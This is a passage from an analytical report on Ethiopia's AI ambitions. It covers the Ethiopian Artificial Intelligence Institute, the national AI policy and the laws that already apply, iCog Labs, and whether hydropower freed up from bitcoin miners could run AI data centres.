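### An African centre of excellence, and foreign partners

The institute has held the title "African Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence" since November 2023, when African ICT ministers accepted a proposal to grant it at the same Addis Ababa meeting that approved the outline of the AU's strategy. Ethiopian broadcaster FBC's *EAII becomes African Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence* (2023) bases this on a statement by Ethiopia's innovation ministry. The Direction générale du Trésor, part of the French finance ministry, also reports the ministers' approval and treats it as a first step towards Ethiopia's continental ambitions for 2030.

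In April 2026 the Peace and Security Council asked the AU Commission to explore setting up an African Centre of Excellence on AI, although ministers had already given the institute that title. Most likely, the title came without an AU budget or continental duties, neither of which FBC mentions. It may still help Ethiopia if the Commission looks for a host for the new centre.

Foreign partners have shown more interest, especially in 2026. On 16 February the institute, the UN Development Programme and Addis Ababa University opened the AI UniPod, a centre with laboratories, robotics space and high-performance computers. In November it hosted 51 start-up founders from 12 African countries for a ten-day residency. Japan's ambassador put his country's support for AI skills and digital innovation in Africa at about $1 million a year (Romero Rams, 2026, *Etiopía aspira a convertirse en centro de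 investigación IA de África*). This is a small sum for a continent, though other partners have not announced figures.

On 16 July Ethiopia became one of the 29 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body launched by China and based in Shanghai. The innovation minister, Belete Molla, signed for Ethiopia. He cited the country's AI institute and policy as signs of progress, according to Addis Fortune's *Ethiopia Joins Global AI Cooperation Body as Founding Member*. *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (Addamah, 2026) explains that the organisation is meant to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is safe, fair and beneficial. These aims are too broad to show what membership will require of Ethiopia.

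A week later Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, visited the EAII. His Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments, and the EAII agreed to expand cooperation on technical skills and AI in public services, according to the ENA report in allAfrica's *Tony Blair Backs Ai-Driven Public Service Reform During Visit to Ethiopia's AI Institute* (2026). Russia approached the EAII in August. Whitehead's *Russia Courts Ethiopia's AI Institute* (2026) lists research, skills and technology transfer as the priorities, and counts this as Russia's second approach to an African AI programme that year. Abiy responded at the Russia–Africa summit in October by inviting Russian universities to teach and do research at Medemer, according to an ENA report in allAfrica's *PM Abiy Invites Russian Institutions to Partner With Ethiopia's AI University* (2026).

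Ethiopia is avoiding dependence on any one foreign power. This approach is sensible for a country that wants "technological sovereignty", as Abiy put it at the summit, but so far it has produced more cooperation agreements than joint research.

### The National AI Policy

The government took two years to develop its National AI Policy, Worku said in FBC's *Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute launches 3rd AI Summer Camp 2024* (2024). FBC's *Ethiopia Finalizing National Policy on AI* (2023) reported that the innovation ministry was "finalizing" the text in June 2023, but the Council of Ministers did not approve it until 27 June 2024. That was three weeks before the AU adopted its own strategy, which may be why Ethiopia is not on the AU's list of six countries with AI strategies.

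Ethiopia's national AI policy aims to make the country an African centre of excellence in AI development by 2035. The weaknesses it identifies are poor digital infrastructure, too few skilled people, weak data governance and the lack of a comprehensive legal or ethical framework. To address them, it calls for AI education, data centres and shared computing resources, better public data, and incentives for start-ups. The OECD's summary, *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lists farming, health, education and public services among the priority fields. The policy's principles include fairness, transparency, accountability, and respect for human rights and cultural values.

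The EAII coordinates the work, and the policy also provides for a national steering committee. The policy takes a risk-based approach and calls for impact assessments for risky uses of AI, in which an agency would examine a system's possible harms. Because the policy is not a statute, a citizen could not sue a ministry for breaching the policy if it skipped an assessment. The guidelines on fairness, explainability and human oversight are explicitly non-binding.

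Within a month of the policy's approval, the institute said it had prepared a strategy and operational plans, according to ENA's *Ethiopia Gives Priority to Enhance National Capacity in AI* (2024). The AI bill could eventually make parts of the policy enforceable. Kinfe Yilma, a law lecturer at Leeds, met the institute's director of legal and policy affairs, Hana Teshome, on a visit connected with his 2025 book on AI governance. The drafting team promised to incorporate his comments before sending the bill for adoption. In July 2026 the Blavatnik School of Government still described AI regulation in Ethiopia as "policy-level".

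Other laws may address AI sooner. For example, Addis Fortune reports in *The Ethiopian Statistics Service Moves to Embed AI, Big Data* that the national statistics service is promoting a bill that would bring AI and big data into official statistics.

### From Digital Ethiopia 2025 to Digital Ethiopia 2030

Ethiopia also has a broader digital programme alongside its AI policy. The first plan, Digital Ethiopia 2025, focused on farming, manufacturing, tourism and IT-enabled services. The cabinet approved its successor in November 2025, according to ENA's *Council of Ministers Approves Digital Ethiopia 2030 Strategy* (2025).

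The Government of Ethiopia's *Digital Ethiopia 2030* lists the AU's Continental AI Strategy among the documents it aligns with. In it, the government promises computing capacity for AI, a government cloud under national control, and a national data exchange that would let public systems share information. The government also reports that it has digitised over 800 services, and that new one-stop Mesob centres offer 180 services from 23 agencies. But only 45 per cent of the population uses the internet, and Ethiopia ranked 169th of 193 countries in the UN's 2024 index of digital government.

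The strategy is unusually candid about past plans, which it says had trouble "not in planning, but in execution". To improve execution, it provides for a public dashboard, annual progress reports and oversight by a Digital Transformation Council. These measures will help only if the government also reports which targets it has missed.

### The laws that already apply

The most important binding law for AI is the Personal Data Protection Proclamation, No. 1321/2024, an act of the federal parliament. 5A Law Firm's *AI, Personal Data Protection, And Corporate Liability In Ethiopia* (2026) calls it Ethiopia's first comprehensive data protection law. Like the AU's Malabo Convention, which Ethiopia has not ratified, the law protects people against serious decisions that software makes alone. It also gives them a right to human intervention.

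The proclamation also requires organisations to store personal data collected in Ethiopia on servers in the country. They need approval to send sensitive data abroad, which could affect a hospital that wants a foreign AI service to analyse patient records. After a data leak, the organisation must notify the Ethiopian Communications Authority, and normally the people affected, within 72 hours of finding out.

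A separate law, Proclamation 1284/2023, governs Fayda, the national digital identity system. More than 25 million people had enrolled by September 2025, and 55 services used it to check identities. The data protection rules matter a great deal for Fayda because it holds biometric data and makes it easier to link a person's records across agencies, although it is not an AI system.

The Computer Crime Proclamation of 2016 criminalises unauthorised access, illegal interception and computer fraud, whether or not the offender uses AI. It also requires service providers to keep traffic data, the records of who communicated with whom and when, for at least a year. If an attack on critical infrastructure seems imminent, the attorney general can authorise interception without a warrant, and a court must rule on related orders within 48 hours.

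Older laws can also hold back AI development. Teshager Dagne, who holds a research chair in AI governance at York University in Canada, says that Ethiopian hospitals, schools and agencies have plenty of data but that researchers have no direct way to use it. He told Capital Newspaper that institutions often claim copyright over public records (*AI threatens traditional legal frameworks and intellectual property rights*, 2026). He also worries about authors whose books end up in training data without permission or payment. These problems call for different reforms, because the government could open its own records to researchers without weakening authors' rights.

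### An example: AI in a courtroom

In January 2024 the Federal Supreme Court and the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute introduced the Smart Court System, which transcribes hearings automatically, supports virtual hearings and has a chatbot for questions about cases and appointments. By the end of 2025 it covered 24 federal branches.

Suppose a witness in a criminal trial says "I did not see him" and the transcription software leaves out the "not". The data protection law covers the storage and security of the witness's personal data. The constitution gives the accused the right to see the evidence and question prosecution witnesses, so a defence lawyer has grounds to object. But the right against automated decisions is of little use, because a judge still gives the verdict, even if it relies on the faulty transcript.

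Ethiopia has no public guidelines on how judges should use AI tools or handle their output as evidence, and AI training is not mandatory for judges, prosecutors, lawyers or police. The Electronic Transactions Proclamation of 2020 accepts electronic messages as evidence, but it excludes court procedures, summonses and arrest orders where other laws require writing or a signature. A short practice direction could fill much of the gap by requiring courts to keep the audio and let either side challenge the transcript. The Blavatnik School of Government recommends directions on AI-assisted records and stronger rules on disclosing the AI tools that police and courts use.

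The risks would be greater if courts used software to decide who gets bail. There is no report of courts doing this or of prosecutors using AI. The police are moving faster, and in February 2026 Abiy launched an unmanned police station where people can report crimes and pay fines, with officers available by video. Reports at the launch did not mention AI, but reports the next month described AI-driven kiosks.

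### Disinformation, surveillance and internet shutdowns

Ethiopia's disinformation law, Proclamation 1185/2020, punishes people who spread information they knew or should have known was false, if it is highly likely to cause public disturbance, violence or conflict. It covers fake videos made with AI as well as false written posts. Before parliament passed the law, Human Rights Watch warned that its vague definitions could let officials punish critics. The government argued that it needed the law because online hatred and falsehoods were contributing to ethnic violence.

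Rights groups' fears about surveillance have a precedent. In several reports up to 2017, the year before Abiy took office, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked the government to spyware attacks on Ethiopian dissidents abroad. Those attacks needed a separate operation against each target. Biometric identity records, a year of traffic data and a police app that collects locations could make it much easier to watch many people at once, especially with AI to search the results. This is a strong reason to want a data protection authority that can refuse requests from the security services, though it does not show that the present government uses the data for mass surveillance.

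Internet shutdowns have affected far more people. Tigray, in the north, lost its connection when war broke out in November 2020, and most of the region stayed offline for about two years. The authorities also restricted mobile internet in the Amhara region from August 2023, during fighting there. Access Now, a digital rights group, has campaigned against shutdowns, arguing that they hide abuses and cut civilians off from information and help. Abiy defended the practice in 2019, saying that the internet was not a basic need like water or air and that his government would cut it when necessary to save lives. That position is harder to reconcile with Digital Ethiopia 2030, which is moving public services online, because people in the affected region cannot use those services or join a virtual court hearing during a shutdown.

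## Private AI firms, engineers and electricity for computing in Ethiopia

Ethiopia's first AI laboratory was a private company, iCog Labs. Getnet Aseffa, an Ethiopian computer scientist, founded it in Addis Ababa in 2013 with Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, seven years before the government opened its own research centre. The company was first called Addis AI Lab, according to Zoma's *Artificial Intelligence In Addis* (2013). Getnet told the magazine that Africans should prepare for the "technological singularity", the point at which machines surpass human intelligence.

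Foreign customers paid for much of iCog Labs' everyday work. Its programmers in Addis Ababa wrote software and analysed data for clients in the United States, Canada, Japan, Hong Kong and Germany, according to the company directory Motherbase. iCog's *About Us* lists among its partners Novamente and Biomind, two American firms linked to Goertzel, a university laboratory in Hong Kong, and Japan's aid agency. iCog also contributed code to OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source project to build an AI with abilities as general as a person's.

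iCog is best known for its connection to Sophia, a humanoid robot from the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. Goertzel led the software team as Hanson's chief scientist, according to TWIML's *Ben Goertzel*. When Sophia visited Addis Ababa in 2018, it told Abiy that his "friends" had taught it a little Amharic, as Almost Emerging's *These Tools Not Only Have The Power To Disrupt* recounts. Those friends were probably iCog's programmers, but the anecdote does not show how much of the other software came from Ethiopia.

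As of 2026, iCog Labs says it has more than 200 experts and is located in Dubai and Addis Ababa. Its research projects include a program that writes other programs, a model of motivation and emotion, and a tool that finds surprising patterns in a knowledge base. It also works on products for longevity research, online media and automated literature searches. Much of this work is part of the network around SingularityNET, a blockchain-based marketplace for AI services that Goertzel leads. iCog has shown that a firm in Addis Ababa can do AI research for foreign clients for over a decade. But it depends heavily on one group of related ventures, whose approach to general AI has fallen far behind large language models.

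### Training engineers and keeping them

iCog has also tried to find new talent. Its Solve IT competition runs for ten months and is open to people aged 18 to 28 in Addis Ababa and 14 other cities, according to CIPE's *iCog Labs*. Karas-Delcourt, a journalist who visited the laboratory, watched a small robot find a ball and kick it. The robot was Chinese, but Getnet said a student had developed its processor in Ethiopia.

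The state's programmes are much larger. The 5 Million Coders scheme, backed by the United Arab Emirates, offers free introductory courses online, and the Government of Ethiopia plans to expand it under Digital Ethiopia 2030. Another programme, Mesirat, has $48 million to train two million young people. A third is meant to reach 800,000 students and 35,000 instructors at 50 universities through online learning. Such schemes can teach many people to use digital tools, but Mesirat's budget of $24 per person is too small to train engineers.

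The AI UniPod, the innovation centre inside the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute, offers more intensive help to fewer people. The UN Development Programme paid for its computers, software, furniture and specialised training, according to *Ethiopia Launches an AI UniPod* (UNDP, 2026), and Addis Ababa University provides access to students and teachers. The 51 founders at its November 2026 residency received training, mentoring and help with product development. Japan's ambassador told Romero Rams that the programme lets Japanese companies run joint pilots with African start-ups. If those pilots lead to contracts, they will probably help the founders more than the training did.

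These numbers don't show how many trainees become engineers, or how many of those stay in Ethiopia. Foreign contracts like iCog's are one way to keep them, since programmers can earn money from abroad without emigrating, although the client usually owns the result. Local demand may be the harder problem. According to Capital Newspaper's *Experts urge sovereign AI models tailored to African realities* (2026), Joan Otieno Nyango of Jomo Kenyatta University in Kenya thinks the main bottleneck in Africa is organisations' ability to use customised AI, rather than a lack of talent. If she is right, training more people without more local employers will mainly supply workers to companies elsewhere.

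### How much computing the dam could power

Ethiopia's best argument for hosting AI computing is cheap hydropower. The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile, which Abiy inaugurated in September 2025, has a capacity of about 5,150 megawatts (MW). The river does not carry enough water to run every turbine all year, so the average output is much lower. Addis Fortune (2025) puts expected output at 15,760 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, which works out to an average of about 1,800 MW, or 35 per cent of capacity.

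The research group Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), estimates that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2 in the United States, has 946 MW of IT power. The dam's average output is 1.9 times that figure, but cooling and other equipment also need electricity. If they added a fifth to the site's demand, it would draw about 1,135 MW, or 63 per cent of the dam's average output.

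Ethiopia also needs the dam's electricity for other uses. In the first quarter of the fiscal year that began in July 2026, the dam produced 3,790 GWh, half of the country's electricity, according to Capital Newspaper's *EEP’s power export revenue reaches $76.62 million in the first quarter* (2026). All Ethiopian plants averaged roughly 3,400 MW that quarter, so a single site like Colossus 2 would use about a third of national output.

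### Selling electricity to bitcoin miners

Bitcoin miners have already taken nearly that much. Their machines compete to find a number that completes the next block of transactions, and the winner earns bitcoin. Electricity is their main running cost, so they go where it is cheap. After China banned mining in 2021, miners, mainly Chinese companies, moved to Ethiopia, and some brought older machines that were no longer profitable elsewhere (Nanyang Technological University, 2025). Foreign miners have to deal with Ethiopia's cybersecurity agency as well as Ethiopian Electric Power, the state utility, according to the US government's International Trade Administration.

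The utility charged miners about 3.2 US cents per kilowatt-hour. According to The Deep Dive's *Hydropower To Bitcoin*, it justified this by saying that it lacked the transmission lines to bring the power to other customers and would otherwise have wasted it. It also wanted dollars. Kana Television's *Ethiopian Electric Power Earned $475.5 Million in Foreign Currency This Fiscal Year* puts revenue from data mining at $25 million in 2023/24, $220 million in 2024/25 and $335.5 million in 2025/26. Nanyang Technological University gives $55 million for an early year. Perhaps most customers then still paid in birr, the Ethiopian currency, and the $25 million figure leaves them out. By 2025/26 miners supplied 71 per cent of the utility's foreign currency.

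Cryptocurrency miners used 27 per cent of Ethiopia's electricity production in 2024/25, according to Addis Fortune. That was about 6,800 GWh, or an average of 775 MW. At 3.2 cents per kWh, it would have cost about $217 million, which is close to the reported revenue. Capital Newspaper's *El Niño drought threatens Ethiopian power supply to crypto miners* (2026) puts miners' full demand at nearly a third of installed capacity, which would be more than 3,000 MW. That is implausible because it is about as much as the whole country generates on average, so a third of output is more likely.

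The utility has tried, inconsistently, to limit the industry. It stopped issuing new permits when 25 firms were operating and nearly 20 were waiting, according to Mariblock's *Ethiopia halts new crypto mining permits as power capacity reaches limit*. In August 2025 its chief executive, Ashebir Balcha, said it would sign no more contracts and intended to end the existing ones, according to The Energy Mag's *Ethiopia Intends to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining Citing Grid Strain* (2025). A year later it had contracts with 39 companies, 31 of them fully operational, and miners provided about 35 per cent of its revenue.

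Higher prices may discourage miners more than the announced phase-out has. Since December 2025 the utility has charged them according to the time of day and the level of supply it guarantees. An industry representative told Addis Fortune that the price would exceed six cents by the third year, and warned that companies might leave for other African countries.

When the rains failed, reservoir inflows fell by about 20 per cent, and the utility cut the miners' supply to 75 per cent of the contracted amount, then to 50 and then to 23, although the contracts had promised 98 per cent. Yaregal (2026), in *Ethiopia Cuts Power Supply to Data Mining Firms by 75%, CEO Reveals*, quotes Ashebir as saying that he would not restore supply to miners "while leaving our people in the dark". In September the utility threatened to end the contracts if the drought got worse.

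The newest accounts show that technology companies, presumably mostly miners, provided 26.7 per cent of the utility's domestic revenue in the quarter from July 2026. That works out at about 6.5 billion birr, roughly half their quarterly average for the previous year. Ashebir had called electricity exports a secondary priority too, but they beat their target by 26 per cent, so the miners bore most of the shortage.

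The owner of one 80 MW site is also in a dispute with its power supplier over unpaid bills. On 28 September the supplier gave the owner ten days to pay or lose its collateral. The mining company BitFuFu had paid $4.1 million towards buying the owner and installed about 13,700 machines at the site. According to Capital Newspaper's *BitFuFu evaluates terminating $4.1M Ethiopian bitcoin mining deal amid power dispute* (2026), BitFuFu may cancel the purchase and ask for its money and machines back.

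### Why a bitcoin mine cannot become an AI data centre overnight

The bitcoin machines at these sites are useless for AI. Their chips have one calculation built into their circuits, a scrambling function called SHA-256, which they repeat trillions of times a second. Training an AI model requires multiplying huge tables of numbers, keeping the results in fast memory and passing them constantly between thousands of chips. No software update can make a mining chip do this. An AI company that took over a mine would get land, a grid connection, buildings and some cooling, but it would probably have to replace much of the cooling because AI chips produce far more heat per rack.

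The two businesses also need different things from a power company. At 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one kilowatt of equipment for a year costs about $280. BitFuFu's machines have an average book value of only $127 each, so whether they make money depends on the price of electricity, and switching them off for a month wastes little capital. An advanced AI chip uses about a kilowatt but costs tens of thousands of dollars, so its owner cares much more about keeping it running than about saving a few cents per kilowatt-hour.

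This considerably weakens the case for AI in Ethiopia. Miners suit a hydropower system because the utility can cut them off in a dry year, whereas an AI data centre would need a reliable supply even then. The utility now sells power with guaranteed availability, but investors would remember that it promised miners 98 per cent availability and delivered 23 per cent. Hydropower provided 98 per cent of Ethiopia's electricity in the latest quarter and wind provided the rest, so the grid has little to fall back on when rivers are low.

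Electricity is only one of the requirements:

- **Chips and foreign currency.** Ethiopia would have to import the chips and pay in dollars. The gap between the official and parallel exchange rates has narrowed from over 100 per cent to about 15, according to the World Bank, but exporters still have to surrender some of their foreign earnings. That would affect a data centre selling computing abroad.
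- **Transmission.** The power has to reach the site without interruptions. The utility is speeding up 18 grid projects before Addis Ababa hosts the COP32 climate summit in November 2027, according to 2merkato's *EEP Fast-Tracks 18 Power Grid Projects Ahead of COP32*.
- **Fibre.** Ethiopia has no coast, so its international traffic must cross a neighbouring country to reach an undersea cable. This matters less for training a model than for answering users abroad.
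- **Customers.** Ethiopian banks and ministries need data storage, and the data protection law gives them a reason to keep it in the country. Few of them need thousands of AI chips.

### Data centres in operation and on paper

The commercial data centres now open in Addis Ababa are small by AI standards. Wingu Africa, a Djibouti-based company, runs one in the city's ICT Park with up to 800 racks and 10 MW of power. It is connected to two substations and has its own generators, according to Data Center Map's *Wingu Africa Data Center Addis Abba*. Raxio opened another in November 2023, according to Ranjan's *Raxio Data Centres Launches State-of-the-Art Facility in Addis Ababa* (2023). TelecomTalk gives its capacity as 800 racks and up to 3 MW. Together the two have up to 13 MW, about a seventieth of Colossus 2's IT power. The state company Ethio Telecom also runs several data halls, mainly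 for its own services such as mobile money, according to Loline Mag's *Inside Ethiopia's Data Centers*.

These centres mostly host ordinary computing. Ethiopian Electric Utility, the state company that distributes power to homes, moved critical systems to Wingu in 2025 (Onyeagoro, 2025, *Wingu Africa Hosts Mission-Critical Infrastructure for Ethiopian Electric Utility*). Wingu has also agreed with the government's AI institute to support start-ups with data centre services. Capital Newspaper (2025) reported about 60 data centres in Ethiopia, but some also mine bitcoin, so the total is a poor measure of capacity for AI.

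The larger AI facilities, including the government cloud and AI computing capacity in Digital Ethiopia 2030, are still plans. Data Center Dynamics' *Wingu.Africa inaugurates Ethiopia data center* reports that two other companies, Red Fox and ScutiX, had projects under way in the ICT Park when Wingu opened, but it is not clear whether they finished them. The Russian company BitCluster's $250 million facility outside Addis Ababa is for cryptocurrency mining and was still seeking a power contract in December 2025.

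### The World Bank's advice and households without electricity

The government wants Ethiopia to be a leading African centre for AI research by 2030. At the opening of the AI UniPod, the deputy prime minister, Temesgen Tiruneh, defined sovereignty as control over one's own data and the development of local digital solutions. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August 2026, recommends a cheaper route for developing countries in general, which is to adopt existing AI tools first, then adapt them to local languages and needs, and only later try to build frontier models. The Bank expects the largest benefits from adapting and considers frontier models unrealistic for most of these countries in the near future.

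Whitehead (2026), in *World Bank Tells Ethiopia to Adopt and Adapt AI*, applies the advice to Ethiopia. He expects AI to have a fairly small immediate effect on jobs there and sees weak infrastructure and a lack of skills as obstacles. Speakers at a workshop in Addis Ababa that September gave the opposite advice, urging Africans to build "sovereign" foundation models, the large general models that other AI tools are built on, instead of passively adopting foreign ones. The University of Michigan and Addis Ababa University organised the event with money from Schmidt Sciences, an American funder.

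The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The World Bank also warns against depending on a single supplier, and a team that retrains an open model to handle Amharic or Afan Oromo is adapting AI in the Bank's sense. That work would need only a few racks in an existing data centre. The Bank's proposed order is right for Ethiopia because building a frontier model from scratch would need hundreds of megawatts and billions of dollars, and the result would have to compete with models that Ethiopians can already use.

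It also leaves more electricity for households. Only 54 per cent of Ethiopians have access to electricity, according to Capital Newspaper in September 2026, while the government's figure for 2024 is 63 per cent nationally and 45 per cent in rural areas. A new national plan would bring electricity to 32.5 million households within ten years, about 28 million of them through the grid. The plan needs more than $18 billion, and the government hopes to get nearly $11 billion of this from the World Bank and other partners. They have not yet committed the money, according to Capital Newspaper's *Ethiopia seeks $11 billion for National Electrification Plan* (2026).

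Turning off the miners would not by itself connect any of these homes, which need power lines, transformers and meters. The miners' payments could help to buy this equipment, though last year's $335.5 million was less than a fifth of the plan's annual cost. Competition for power will grow as more homes are connected. An average Ethiopian household uses about 430 kilowatt-hours a year, judging by Capital Newspaper's figures, so 28 million households would need about 12,000 GWh a year, or three-quarters of the dam's expected output. A data centre that opens in the next few years with a long-term supply guarantee would still be drawing power when those households are on the grid.

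Some people can use AI before they are connected to the grid. The World Bank recommends "small AI", low-cost tools that work through text messages and voice calls on basic phones. A farmer could get a weather forecast in Afan Oromo this way, even if the nearest reliable power supply is in the next town.
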